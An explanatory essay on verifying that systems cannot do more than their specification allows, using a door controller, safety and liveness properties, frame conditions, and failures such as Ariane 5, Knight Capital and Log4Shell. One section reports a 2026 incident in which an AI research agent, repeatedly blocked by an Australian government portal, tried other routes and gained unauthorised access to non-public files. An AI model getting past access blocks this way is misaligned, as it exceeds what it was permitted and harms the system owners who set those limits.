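# Verifying that a system cannot do more than its specification allows

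## What it means for a system to do more than its specification

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what the system must do and what it may do. A system can fail by leaving out something the specification requires or by doing something it does not allow. People usually notice an omission because somebody asked for the missing function and tries to use it. An extra function can go unnoticed for years, because nobody expects it, until an accident or an attacker triggers it. This problem occurs in aircraft software, door locks, cash machines and computer chips, and more recently in trained AI models, whose behaviour no programmer wrote line by line.

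The demand that a system do nothing extra is old. Daw and Holloway observe in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that almost all standards in aviation and other industries call for a product to have a proper specification, do everything in it, and "do nothing it is not supposed to do". The last requirement is hard to check because it concerns behavior that nobody has listed.

### The door controller and the two conditions

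An electronic door controller, for example, receives a 64-bit badge number from a card reader. If the number is on its list, it opens the door for five seconds. It records the event, and it should do nothing else.

Commercial controllers are similar. In *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, Stockenreitner and Schober of the security firm SEC Consult describe the typical one as a box near the door that checks a badge holder's permissions, signals the lock and keeps a log. They took apart a door system that dormakaba sells to airports and energy providers, among others, and found more than 20 vulnerabilities. An outsider could use them to open doors in numerous ways.

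A behaviour of the controller is one possible run: the whole sequence of badge numbers going in, door openings and log entries coming out, and changes to its memory along the way. Let R be the set of runs that the specification requires, P the set that it permits, and B the set that the controller can actually show. Then there are two conditions to meet:

R ⊆ B (everything required is present)

B ⊆ P (everything present is permitted)

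Let R be the runs the specification requires, P the runs it permits, and B the runs the system can produce. A run in R but not in B is missing functionality, and a run in B but not in P is extra behaviour. P is normally larger than R because specifications leave some details open. For example, a specification might require a log entry without fixing its wording.

The conditions are independent. If P rules out only wrong openings, overlong openings and false log entries, a controller that never opens the door satisfies B ⊆ P, but R ⊆ B fails because employees can't get in. In *Security*, Irvine calls this sort of product a "secure brick". A controller that opens for every badge number lets every employee in, so R ⊆ B holds. But B ⊆ P fails for nearly all of the 2^64 possible numbers, and the staff could use the door for years without noticing.

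If a system can respond to the same inputs in more than one way, R ⊆ B is too weak a requirement. A controller that opens for a listed badge only half the time satisfies it, because the required run is among the controller's possible runs. This problem does not arise if the inputs and starting state determine the response. Otherwise, the requirement has to constrain every run, as Alpern and Schneider's definitions do (see below).

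Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) states correctness in nearly the same form as B ⊆ P: "Every visible code behavior is a spec behavior." The word "visible" matters because a specification may leave out something an observer can measure. Suppose the controller takes slightly longer to reject a number that resembles a listed one. If the specification covers only the door and the log, that delay is not part of any behaviour, so B ⊆ P can hold even though someone who times the rejections may learn something about the list.

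Behavior counts as "extra" only relative to some specification. In a discussion printed with Foley and Pieczul's *The Dark Side of the Code*, the computer scientist Bruce Christianson credits Edsger Dijkstra with the remark that a system without a formal specification can never be insecure, only surprising. The specification can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote along with machine-checked proofs. One routine in the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest version. Every proof about run-time errors still succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the defect.

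Omissions from the specification do similar damage. *What was Said, What was not Said* (2025), a paper on emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants, points out that a requirement missing from the requirements document will also be missing from the design, and then from the verification. If nobody wrote down that the controller must not send its badge list over the network, probably nobody will check whether it does.

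### Two overlapping circles

The best-known picture of the problem comes from Thompson and Whittaker's *Testing for Software Security* (2002), which draws two overlapping circles, one for what the software is supposed to do and one for what it actually does. Traditional bugs, where the software did the wrong thing or did too little, lie in the part of the first circle outside the second. The part of the second circle outside the first contains whatever the software does beyond what it is supposed to do. Thompson and Whittaker claim that security bugs "typically manifest themselves as additional behavior".

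Their example is a media player that plays every file flawlessly but, while doing so, writes an unencrypted copy to temporary storage, which is useful mainly to pirates. A tester who checks the playback finds nothing wrong. They argue that testers miss such bugs because they have learned to look for absent or incorrect output, and correct output masks the side effect. A year later, *Learning Security QA from the Vulnerability Researchers* (Wysopal, 2003) reprinted the circles and likewise complained that most testers look only for functions that the program lacks.

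A follow-up article, *Red-Team Application Security Testing* (2003), gives some evidence for "typically". It describes a study of thousands of security bugs discovered after release, drawn from public sources such as CERT and Bugtraq. For each bug, the researchers asked what had caused it, what symptoms should have alerted a tester, and what kind of test would have exposed it. Although the study covered many bugs, its aim was to invent test techniques, so "typically" is better read as a pattern that experienced people saw than as a measured share.

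The claim also does not fit some security failures. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, count denial of service among the results of a security flaw, and an attacker who jams the controller so that nobody can enter has caused missing functionality. The classification also depends on whether one looks at the code or at the runs. If someone deletes the line that compares the badge with the list, the code is missing a check, but the door opens many more times than it should. The definitions of R, B and P are based on runs, so the deleted line counts as a cause of extra behaviour. Software that does one thing in place of another both omits required behaviour and adds extra behaviour, although Thompson and Whittaker classify this as a traditional bug.

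### Bad things and good things

Theorists draw a related distinction between "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this distinction, representing a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as any set of such sequences. If a program stops, its last state is repeated forever. A program has a property if all its runs are in the set.

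A safety property is one where every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, S is a safety property if every run σ outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in S. "The door never opens without a listed badge" is a safety property because once the door has opened without one, nothing that happens later can make the run comply.

A liveness property is one that no finite part of a run can violate. L is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that lies in L. "Whenever someone presents a listed badge, the door eventually opens" is a liveness property because, however long the person has waited, the door might still open.

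Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property X, let S be the smallest safety property that contains X, and let L be the set of all runs except those that are in S but not in X. Then S ∩ L is exactly X, and the rest of the proof shows that L is a liveness property. For the controller, the safety part forbids wrong openings, overlong openings and false log entries, and the liveness part requires that listed badges eventually work. The brick satisfies the whole safety part. The split is useful in practice because the two parts need different proofs. Proving safety requires an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, while proving liveness requires an argument that the program cannot put off the good thing forever.

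Extra behaviour usually breaks a safety property and missing functionality usually breaks a liveness property, but deadlines are an exception. "The door opens within one second of a listed badge" is a safety property, because once the second has passed, nothing the system does later can make up for it. If P includes that deadline, the brick violates B ⊆ P as well. Some prohibitions are neither safety nor liveness properties. Noninterference, for example, requires that changing secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe, so checking it means comparing two runs. A safety property in this sense need not have anything to do with accidents.

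### Where extra behaviour comes from

Extra behaviour gets into a system in at least four ways, and the way it got in affects how one should look for it.

Some extra behavior is documented. Suppose the controller's manual describes a hold-open mode for deliveries that was never requested for this building. Nobody has hidden anything or made an error, but the mode is still outside the building's specification, and anyone who reaches the settings can use it. Landwehr and colleagues give the similar case of a feature for remote debugging or maintenance, which an intruder can also use to get in.

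Other functions are deliberate and undocumented. In an example from the same paper, a cash machine's programmer writes a test that accepts a customer if the typed PIN matches the card or is 9999. In the controller, the corresponding line would open the door if the badge number is on the list or equals one number that the programmer knows. A reviewer would spot such a crude trapdoor, so a careful attacker might hide the number among the legitimate ones on the list.

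Developers add many undocumented functions without malicious intent. Thompson and Whittaker describe hooks that let test programs skip the security checks. Developers intend to remove these hooks before release, but managers then object because they fear destabilising the code. The standard catalogue entry for "hidden functionality", which Backslash Security reproduces, covers accounts that developers build in to save on support costs, as well as the games known as Easter eggs. Irvine mentions a flight simulator inside a popular spreadsheet. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59091* (2026), the dormakaba system's software contained fixed login details for four users, and NIST's entry for the same flaw adds that those users could send commands to open arbitrary doors.

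A plain mistake can have much the same effect. Suppose the programmer stores the listed numbers in 32-bit variables and compares only the lower half of each badge number. Every listed badge still works, but for each one, 2^32 − 1 other badge numbers (more than four billion) also open the door because they share its lower half. Landwehr and colleagues compare such errors to a lazy gatekeeper who does not check all of a traveller's credentials.

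The remaining source is the hardest to find by inspecting one part at a time, because every part is correct. Suppose the log records every attempt. When its storage fills up, the controller restarts and clears the storage, as the log's designer intended. Whenever the controller restarts, the lock releases briefly so that nobody gets trapped in a fire, as the lock's designer intended. A person with an invalid badge can therefore open the door by presenting the badge until the storage is full. Landwehr and colleagues document a class of flaws that arise between parts, in which one program checks a value and another changes it before it is used. They compare the flaw to a gatekeeper who checks someone's papers, gets distracted and loses track of the result.

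"A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws" sorts 50 published flaws by origin. Ten were malicious, eight were intentional but not malicious, and 32 were inadvertent. The cases are not a random sample, so these proportions do not apply to software in general. The reason for sorting by origin does apply generally. More review and ordinary testing should reduce accidental flaws, but will do much less against a programmer who knows about the review and writes the code to survive it.

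### "Does not" and "cannot"

A tester who tries the controller for a month sees a set O of its runs. If every run in O is permitted, the controller *did not* misbehave during the test. The claim that it *cannot* misbehave is B ⊆ P, which covers every input, state and environment under consideration. O ⊆ P does not imply B ⊆ P, because B can contain far more runs than O.

Irvine describes a case in which someone has tampered with a computer so that one particular eight-character user name, followed by one particular eight-character password, gives total control. The two strings are stored in disguised form in the sound card driver, which monitors the keyboard, and not in the password file. There are about 10^19 possible names and as many passwords, so a tester with access only to the keyboard would need 10^38 tests to rule out such tampering. A billion machines, each running 10 million tests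 a second, would take around 10^14 years.

A badge number is eight characters of eight bits each, or 64 bits in all, so the controller has the same roughly 10^19 possible inputs. One machine at Irvine's speed would need about 58,000 years to try each badge number once. Even that would not be enough, because the trigger, meaning the input or condition that sets off the extra behaviour, might be a date. It might also be two badge numbers in succession, which would bring the count back to 10^38.

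A claim that a system "cannot" do something also has to state the conditions under which it holds. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. Their examples include physical causes, such as an attacker heating a memory chip with a hairdryer until the resulting errors break the software's protections. A claim about all badge numbers at room temperature does not cover what the system does when its memory is heated this way.

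An extra capability is anything that some input, setting or further training could make a system do, even if the system never does it in normal use. For example, the controller's processor is a general-purpose computer and could play chess, given the right program. This is normally irrelevant, but Dullien (2011) shows how it can matter. A programmer intends a program's instructions to move it between valid states. If an attacker corrupts the memory, the program enters a state outside that set, and the same instructions keep running. Each further input then moves the program to another state that nobody designed. Dullien calls the result a weird machine, and an attacker can program it by choosing the inputs.

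Safety, here in its everyday sense of freedom from accidents, differs from security in how the inputs are chosen. Suppose exactly one unlisted badge number opens the door. If a faulty reader produced evenly spread random numbers a thousand times a day, it would take some fifty trillion years on average to produce that number, and a safety engineer could reasonably ignore the flaw. An attacker who knows the number can exploit the same flaw in one try. But broken readers tend to get stuck rather than produce evenly spread numbers, so if the bad number is all zeros, a broken reader may produce it within a week.

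### Three claims

Someone vouching for the controller can try to show that it has no extra behaviour, that its extra behaviour is harmless, or that its extra behaviour is confined. These claims are listed from strongest to weakest, and they need quite different evidence.

To claim that the controller has no extra behavior is to claim that B ⊆ P. This requires a specification complete enough to settle which runs are outside P, and an argument that covers every run the controller can produce. For a much simpler device, testing every input would provide such an argument. For 64-bit badge numbers, the argument has to be a proof, which can cover all the numbers at once by reasoning about the comparison instead of executing it. The claim also requires grounds for trusting everything that must work for the argument to hold (the trusted base), such as the compiler, the chip and the program that checked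 the proof.

A weaker requirement is that any extra parts be harmless. Aviation engineers call this property innocuity, meaning that any part the intended behaviour does not need has no unacceptable effect. To show it, they list such parts and assess what each could do under foreseeable conditions. If the controller contains code for a small display that this model does not have, for example, they would check that the code cannot affect the lock or the log, or use up memory that either needs. Nobody can assess a part they have not found, so this is a poor defence against a hidden trapdoor. The assessment may also stop being valid when circumstances change, and code that is harmless under chance inputs can still be useful to an attacker.

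Evidence for confinement concerns a barrier and does not depend on how the software behind it behaves. If a door's lock stays shut without power, a separate timer that cuts power to the release after five seconds will limit every opening, whatever the controller's program does. The timer does not limit who gets in or stop the controller from sending the badge list over the network, so a claim of confinement has to name the effects it covers. Irvine gives three conditions for a barrier that enforces a security policy: nobody can tamper with it, nothing can bypass it, and it is small enough to analyse thoroughly. The analysis still has to show that the barrier lets through nothing it should not, but this claim of absence covers a timer and a switch instead of the whole controller.

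## How extra behaviour causes accidents and security breaches

Showing that a system does nothing extra is expensive, but it can be worth paying for because extra behaviour can cause serious damage. The best evidence comes from official investigations of three failures: a rocket that broke up in 1996, a stockbroker that lost $460 million in 2012, and a flaw in a logging library that forced much of the computer industry to make emergency repairs in 2021. In each case, the damage came through a function that the job did not need.

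### Ariane 5: a function that ran too long

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup, but both ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

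Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It worked out which way was down and which way was north by assuming that the rocket was standing still, so its results meant nothing after lift-off. It kept running after lift-off because of an Ariane 4 requirement more than ten years old. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window could close in that time. The designers therefore let the alignment continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

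The alignment code calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and 36.7 seconds after the ignition command the value no longer fitted. The specification required each unit to respond to any software error by reporting it and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did so, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up. The alignment function would have stopped about ten seconds later, at the end of its 50 seconds.

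Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this assumption against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

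### Knight Capital: a function nobody had used for nine years

Knight Capital handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which could then no longer stop sending orders once it started.

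In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched that function on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. The router sent out millions of smaller orders in response to 212 customer orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others, and it lost more than $460 million closing these positions. While the orders were still going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy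 servers, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The company later agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

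### Log4Shell: a function that strangers could reach

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. In July 2013 a user asked its volunteer maintainers for a way to look up values through JNDI, Java's standard interface for finding data and objects by name. The public request, Apache Log4j's *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, explains that the user wanted each web application on a server to have its own log file, and that JNDI could supply the right name. The user attached the code, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it.

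The request was for lookups in Log4j's configuration, which the people running a system write themselves. But Log4j also performed lookups in the messages it logged, and log messages often contain text from outsiders, such as what someone types into a login page. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, describes the resulting attack. An attacker sends text containing a lookup that points to their own server. The program logs the text, Log4j contacts the server, and the program runs the code that comes back.

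An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December as Log4Shell. It received the highest possible severity score. Five days after it became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about 16 years of work for one person. Even so, attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used it. The Board added that nobody collects authoritative figures on exploitation.

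### Which of the functions were documented

The alignment function and the JNDI lookup were both documented. An Ariane 4 requirement called for the alignment to continue, and the request for the lookup was public. It is less clear whether Power Peg was documented. Knight knew about the code, since it intended to delete it, but had no written protocol for unused code on its servers. According to the SEC, Knight never considered in its periodic reviews whether it needed one.

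The documentation of these functions left out some of what they could do. Nobody had written down that Ariane 5's alignment code could shut down both inertial reference units in flight, that Knight Capital's Power Peg code would no longer stop sending orders once they had been filled, or that a stranger could use a log message to run code through Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board calls the Log4j behaviour "unintended functionality", although the lookup feature itself was intended.

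Ariane 5 is an awkward case for the definition of extra behaviour used so far, because the unit's specification allowed the alignment to run and required the shutdown. The alignment was extra only relative to what the new rocket needed. A check of B ⊆ P against the inherited specification would probably not have flagged it. Nobody planted these functions, unlike the backdoor in the xz compression library and Volkswagen's emissions software, which were meant to escape notice.

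### An AI agent that went beyond its task

In June 2026 an AI agent went beyond its task, and the cause was not a leftover function. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister of Australia, said in *Press conference* (2026) that a research team at OpenAI used an internal model on 18 June to research public spending on medicines. A government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, repeatedly blocked the agent. The agent tried other ways in and gained unauthorised access. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said on 24 September that the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, but that the investigation was continuing.

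OpenAI first told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, in an e-mail to a public mailbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. One of its executives then appeared before Australian lawmakers, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded there that it had botched its handling of the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes e-mails and texts that show delays within the government as well.

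An engineer could have prevented the other failures by deleting or switching off a particular piece of code, but that would not have worked here. The agent got past the blocks because it could try another route when one failed. Its legitimate research required that same ability, which is also a large part of why people use agents.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating extra behaviour as a hazard in its own right goes roughly like this:

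1. Users notice when a function is missing but seldom notice an extra one.
2. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could do harm, covers only the functions that somebody has described.
3. An attacker can choose the one input that matters, however rare it would be by chance.
4. Parts that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years, seven of them without a working counter. The JNDI lookup lasted eight years in a library that programmers downloaded 28.6 million times in three months of 2021. When the maintainers disabled the lookup by default, the developers of brXM, a content management system that used it to sort log entries, noticed and had to write a replacement. These cases support the premise that users notice missing behaviour but not extra behaviour. The people responsible for the software, however, could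 have noticed the extra behaviour. Knight had the 97 e-mails, and researchers at a security conference in 2016 demonstrated how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, but the people responsible did not act on this information.

Knight fits this premise best, since its reviews did not cover unused code. Ariane 5 doesn't fit it, because the engineers had a description of the alignment function, analysed it, identified the conversion that later failed, and decided it was safe. Their mistake was about the conditions in which the function would run. The maintainers of Log4j also had a full description of the lookup and reviewed the code. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have found the problem, but the volunteers had no resources for one. A more accurate premise would be that hazard analysis covers functions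 only in the circumstances people imagine for them. This is weaker in one way, because described functions do get some scrutiny, but it also means that a complete list of functions is not enough.

**Choosing the input.** There was no attacker at Ariane or Knight, and the inputs were not rare. A normal Ariane 5 flight triggered one failure, and ordinary customer orders under the new programme triggered the other. The premise is therefore unnecessary for accidents, which can happen simply because normal use has changed. It is essential for Log4Shell, because a log message would hardly ever contain a lookup pointing to a hostile server by chance, and the investigators found no confirmed use of the flaw by attackers before it became public. The Medicare breach falls in between. Nobody involved seems to have meant any harm, but an agent that keeps trying alternatives until one works can find a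 rare input much as an attacker would.

**Combining.** All three older cases strongly support this premise. At Knight, it was safe to leave Power Peg in place as long as nothing called it, to move the counter as long as nobody used Power Peg again, and to reuse the flag as long as the old code was gone. Another decision, or a slip, broke each of these conditions. On Ariane 5, shutting down a unit after an error made sense for a random hardware fault, because the backup would still work, but not for a software error that both units shared. One could object that some of these parts were never harmless, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board did criticise the shutdown rule in its own right. But the rule had a reasonable purpose, and a reviewer who looked at it separately could easily have approved it.

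### Weird machines

Even a program with no unneeded functions can acquire a dangerous ability. Thomas Dullien's weird machines, mentioned earlier, are an example. Once the program's memory is corrupted, an attacker can use its ordinary instructions as a new computer and program that computer through the inputs.

The door controller's program makes its processor imitate the small machine its programmer intended. But the processor has far more states than the imitation needs. For example, 64 kilobytes of memory can have 2^524,288 possible contents. Some of these correspond to states of the intended machine, and some occur briefly during transitions between those states. Dullien calls all the others weird states.

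A correct program on sound hardware never enters a weird state, but a bug or a physical fault can put it into one. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker brings the program into a suitable normal state, triggers the flaw, and then sends the inputs that lead to the desired result.

How much an attacker gains depends on details outside the specification. Dullien shows this in a later paper, *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017), with a small program that keeps secrets. A user gives it a password and a secret, and it should reveal the secret only to someone who supplies the password. One implementation stores the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the start. The other uses linked lists, where each record contains the memory address of the next. Without faults, both do the same job. Dullien then allows an attacker to flip a single bit of the stored data,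 once.

In the linked-list version, that flipped bit can be enough for an attacker to extract someone else's secret. Suppose each record occupies three memory cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The attacker stores two records, in cells 10 to 12 and 13 to 15. One bit then flips in the link to cell 10, so that it points to cell 11. The program now reads the record one cell too late and takes the number in cell 13 as the next address. That number is a password the attacker typed in, so the attacker can send the program to an address of their choice, and the program will treat whatever is there as a record.

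The array version never uses stored data as an address. A flipped bit may alter a password or a secret, but this doesn't help an attacker who knows neither, and Dullien proves that the attacker can do no better than guess. The same small fault can therefore give an attacker a large capability in one program and essentially none in another with the same specification. However, the proof concerns a tiny program on an idealised computer, and comparable proofs for ordinary software would be far harder.

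Log4Shell did not require a weird machine, because Log4j's code ran as its programmers had written it and the ability to load code from elsewhere already existed.

### When extra behaviour is worth keeping

Most extra behaviour arguably does no harm. Famous failures cannot show how dangerous a typical case is, because people investigate rockets that explode, not the thousands of unused functions that never cause trouble. On Ariane 4, the continued alignment did no damage and once saved a countdown.

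Some users also rely on functions that others regard as surplus. brXM's developers maintained that their particular lookup was not a vulnerability. When the developers of Logback, another logging library, faced a similar question, someone protested on the QOS.ch mailing list that removing all the JNDI code was "just wrong" and would break legitimate uses.

Changing the software also takes work and carries risk. Organisations that upgraded Log4j had to weigh the flaw against possible disruption to their operations, and researchers found three more vulnerabilities in version 2 the same month, each of which needed another release. Knight's losses began with a botched attempt to replace old code, and its emergency removal of the new code made them worse. The Ariane project presumably kept the alignment function for a similar reason. The Inquiry Board thought the engineers had considered it unwise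 to change software that worked well unless they had to.

A protected conversion would have saved the rocket, and the SEC says that a simple second check of the servers could have averted Knight's disaster. But these remedies work only if someone foresees the particular slip or catches it in time, which is one reason to focus on the extra function. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the server that the technician missed in 2012 could not have run it. Removing code also tends to be less risky soon after people stop using it, while they still remember how it works and before anyone has moved its counter or reused its flag.

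A record of harmless operation only covers the conditions in which the system has run. Suppose a building's door controller used a vulnerable version of Log4j and logged only badge numbers, which contain only digits. A visitor could not use a badge to put a malicious lookup into the log, because a lookup needs other characters. If the building's owner later had the controller log visitors' names as well, anyone who could choose the name on their pass could try the attack, even though the library had not changed.

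The disagreement is partly about quantities. Let p be the chance that something sets off the extra function during the system's life, and L the loss if it does. Let V be the function's value to its users, C the cost of removing it, and F the expected loss from faults that the removal introduces. Removal is worthwhile if

pL > V + C + F

The objectors are right when people use the function, the system is stable and outsiders cannot reach it, and any change would need expensive testing. Ariane 4 came close to meeting these conditions. On Ariane 5, V was zero, and p was close to one because a normal flight was enough to trigger the failure. For software that faces the internet, p can jump from almost zero to nearly one on the day a flaw becomes public, so years without an incident are poor evidence that p is low.

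Developers can often restrict a function instead of deleting it or leaving it alone. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, and more generally that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". This would have left the function available during the countdown, the only time it had ever been useful. brXM's replacement intercepts the one fixed lookup the product needs and performs it without using Log4j. brXM's users kept the feature they relied on, and Log4j's general ability to look up whatever a message named could stay switched off.

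## Writing a specification that rules out everything else

The specification should define which functions count as extra, because that has to be decided before anyone can delete or restrict them. The condition B ⊆ P excludes only what P excludes. Many specifications mainly list what a system must do, and such a list excludes much less than readers tend to assume.

Suppose the door controller must open the door for five seconds when someone presents a listed badge, and must record every attempt. A controller that opens for every badge and records every attempt meets both requirements, even if it also e-mails the badge list to a stranger each night. A longer list of required actions doesn't rule out such extra behavior, because each new requirement removes from P only the runs in which a required action is missing. If a run meets the whole list, it still does after we insert an event that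 the list doesn't cover.

People normally infer prohibitions that a request leaves unstated. Someone who hires a decorator to paint the front door doesn't need to add that the windows should keep their colour. But a proof checker uses only the written specification, so a malicious developer can get a valid proof for a program with a trapdoor if the specification doesn't rule the trapdoor out.

### "Changes nothing else"

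Programmers often specify an operation with a precondition, which must be true before the operation starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, gave examples of such specifications becoming long, cumbersome and hard to change. They attributed this to the lack of a way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else".

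They also connected it to the frame problem, which artificial intelligence researchers had known about for roughly twenty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this as the challenge of representing the effects of an action in logic without also having to represent many obvious non-effects. If a robot moves a cup, the walls stay the same colour, but this doesn't follow from a logical description that covers only the cup.

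The number of non-effects grows quickly. Suppose a system has 10 operations and 50 variables, and each operation changes two variables. Specifying everything that stays the same takes 10 × 48 = 480 statements. Adding a 51st variable that no operation should touch requires ten more, and if one is missing, the specification allows that operation to change the variable. Borgida and colleagues found the problem especially severe in object-oriented specifications, where programmers create new kinds of object by extending old ones. An extension can add variables that did not exist when somebody wrote the original specification.

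The usual remedy is a frame condition that lists what the operation may modify. Let M be the set of variables on that list, and let v and v′ be a variable's values before and after the operation. The clause then means

v′ = v for every variable v that is not in M

One short clause replaces the 48 statements for each operation and also protects variables added later. It forbids the program to change any variable accidentally left out of the specification, which the program would otherwise be allowed to change. If the program needs to change that variable, the developer soon notices the omission.

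### The door controller with and without a frame condition

Let the controller have five variables: *list* (the permitted badge numbers), *release* (how many seconds the door opens in response to the current badge), *log*, *settings*, and *sent* (every message the controller has sent over the network). When badge number b arrives at time t, the specification without a frame condition requires

release′ = 5 if b is in list, and 0 otherwise

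log′ = log + (t, b, release′)

This is stricter than a list of required actions, because it keeps the door shut for unlisted badges. But a program could still set the release and the log correctly and then add b to the list. The first time a stranger presented a badge, the door would stay shut. The second time, the badge's number would be on the list, so the specification would require the door to open.

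The specification with a frame condition has one more line:

modifies release, log

This implies list′ = list, so the program fails. A program that changes the settings or sends a message fails as well.

The clause does not protect the variables it names, so the log is safe only because the postcondition fixes its new value completely. If the postcondition only required the new log to contain the new entry, a program could erase all the old entries. The clause prevents the controller from e-mailing the badge list only because *sent* is one of the model's variables. Without *sent*, sending an e-mail would not change anything the specification covers.

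Conditions that compare the state before and after an operation also miss what happens in between. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) illustrates this with an airlock specified in B, a method in which developers write a mathematical specification and prove that a program complies with it. The specification contains the invariant that the two doors are never open together, but B only requires an invariant to hold between operations. A malicious developer can therefore write an operation that opens the first door and, under some secret condition, opens the second one too, waits, and locks the second door again. Both doors are open during the wait, and the proof is still valid.

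Such proofs also assume that only the specified operations can change the state. Jaeger and Hardin point out that another application may alter a file that the proved program relies on, and that an attacker may disturb the circuits directly. For example, a frame condition on the badge-reading operation would not cover a maintenance program that edits the same list.

A specification can also forbid too much. Suppose the author had written "modifies release" and forgotten the log. The log would then have to both gain an entry and stay the same. No program can do that, so P would be empty. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that the design is secure. Jaeger and Hardin give a B specification in which one number must equal both 0 and 1, and most B tools will report it as "100% proven" because the method postpones the relevant check until someone writes the program. Some security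 evaluations require a formal specification but no formal program, so the contradiction could go undetected. A simple safeguard is to write a program that meets the specification, even a useless one.

### Cases the specification leaves open

A specification is partial if it covers only some of the situations in which an operation might run, even if it describes the operation exactly in those situations. Specifiers usually have good reasons for leaving out the rest. They may expect callers to avoid those situations, or may not care what happens in them.

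One of Jaeger and Hardin's examples is a function that returns the first item of a list of numbers. An empty list has no first item. One specification makes every caller prove that the list is not empty. Another allows empty lists but leaves the result open. Under either specification, a malicious developer can deliver a program that returns a secret number when the list is empty. Demanding a proof from the caller doesn't prevent this, because the tool that extracts a runnable program removes all the proofs, and an outsider can pass in an empty list.

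The other example is an operation that reads a file, with the precondition that the file exists. If the user has the right to read the file, the operation returns its contents, and otherwise it returns an empty result. When someone asks for a file that does not exist, the malicious version of this seemingly read-only operation creates a new file containing a secret, which only a user invented by the developer may read. It also leaves the system's count of files unchanged, so the new file is practically invisible.

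This breaks the rule that the count must match the number of files, but the proof still succeeds because B guarantees nothing once a precondition fails. A frame condition would not be guaranteed either. Callers within B must prove that the file exists, but attackers and programs outside B don't have to.

The controller's specification might have the precondition that the card reader sends exactly 64 bits. A developer could then make the controller open the door when it receives 63, without violating the specification. Ordinary badges would never cause this, but someone with access to the reader's wiring could.

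Jaeger and Hardin recommend a specification that is total, meaning it fixes the response in every circumstance, and defensive, meaning the operation checks the conditions itself instead of relying on its callers. In B, an "if" replaces the precondition. When the condition fails and the specification gives no alternative, the operation must do nothing. For the controller, a message of any length other than 64 bits would leave the door shut and be logged as malformed.

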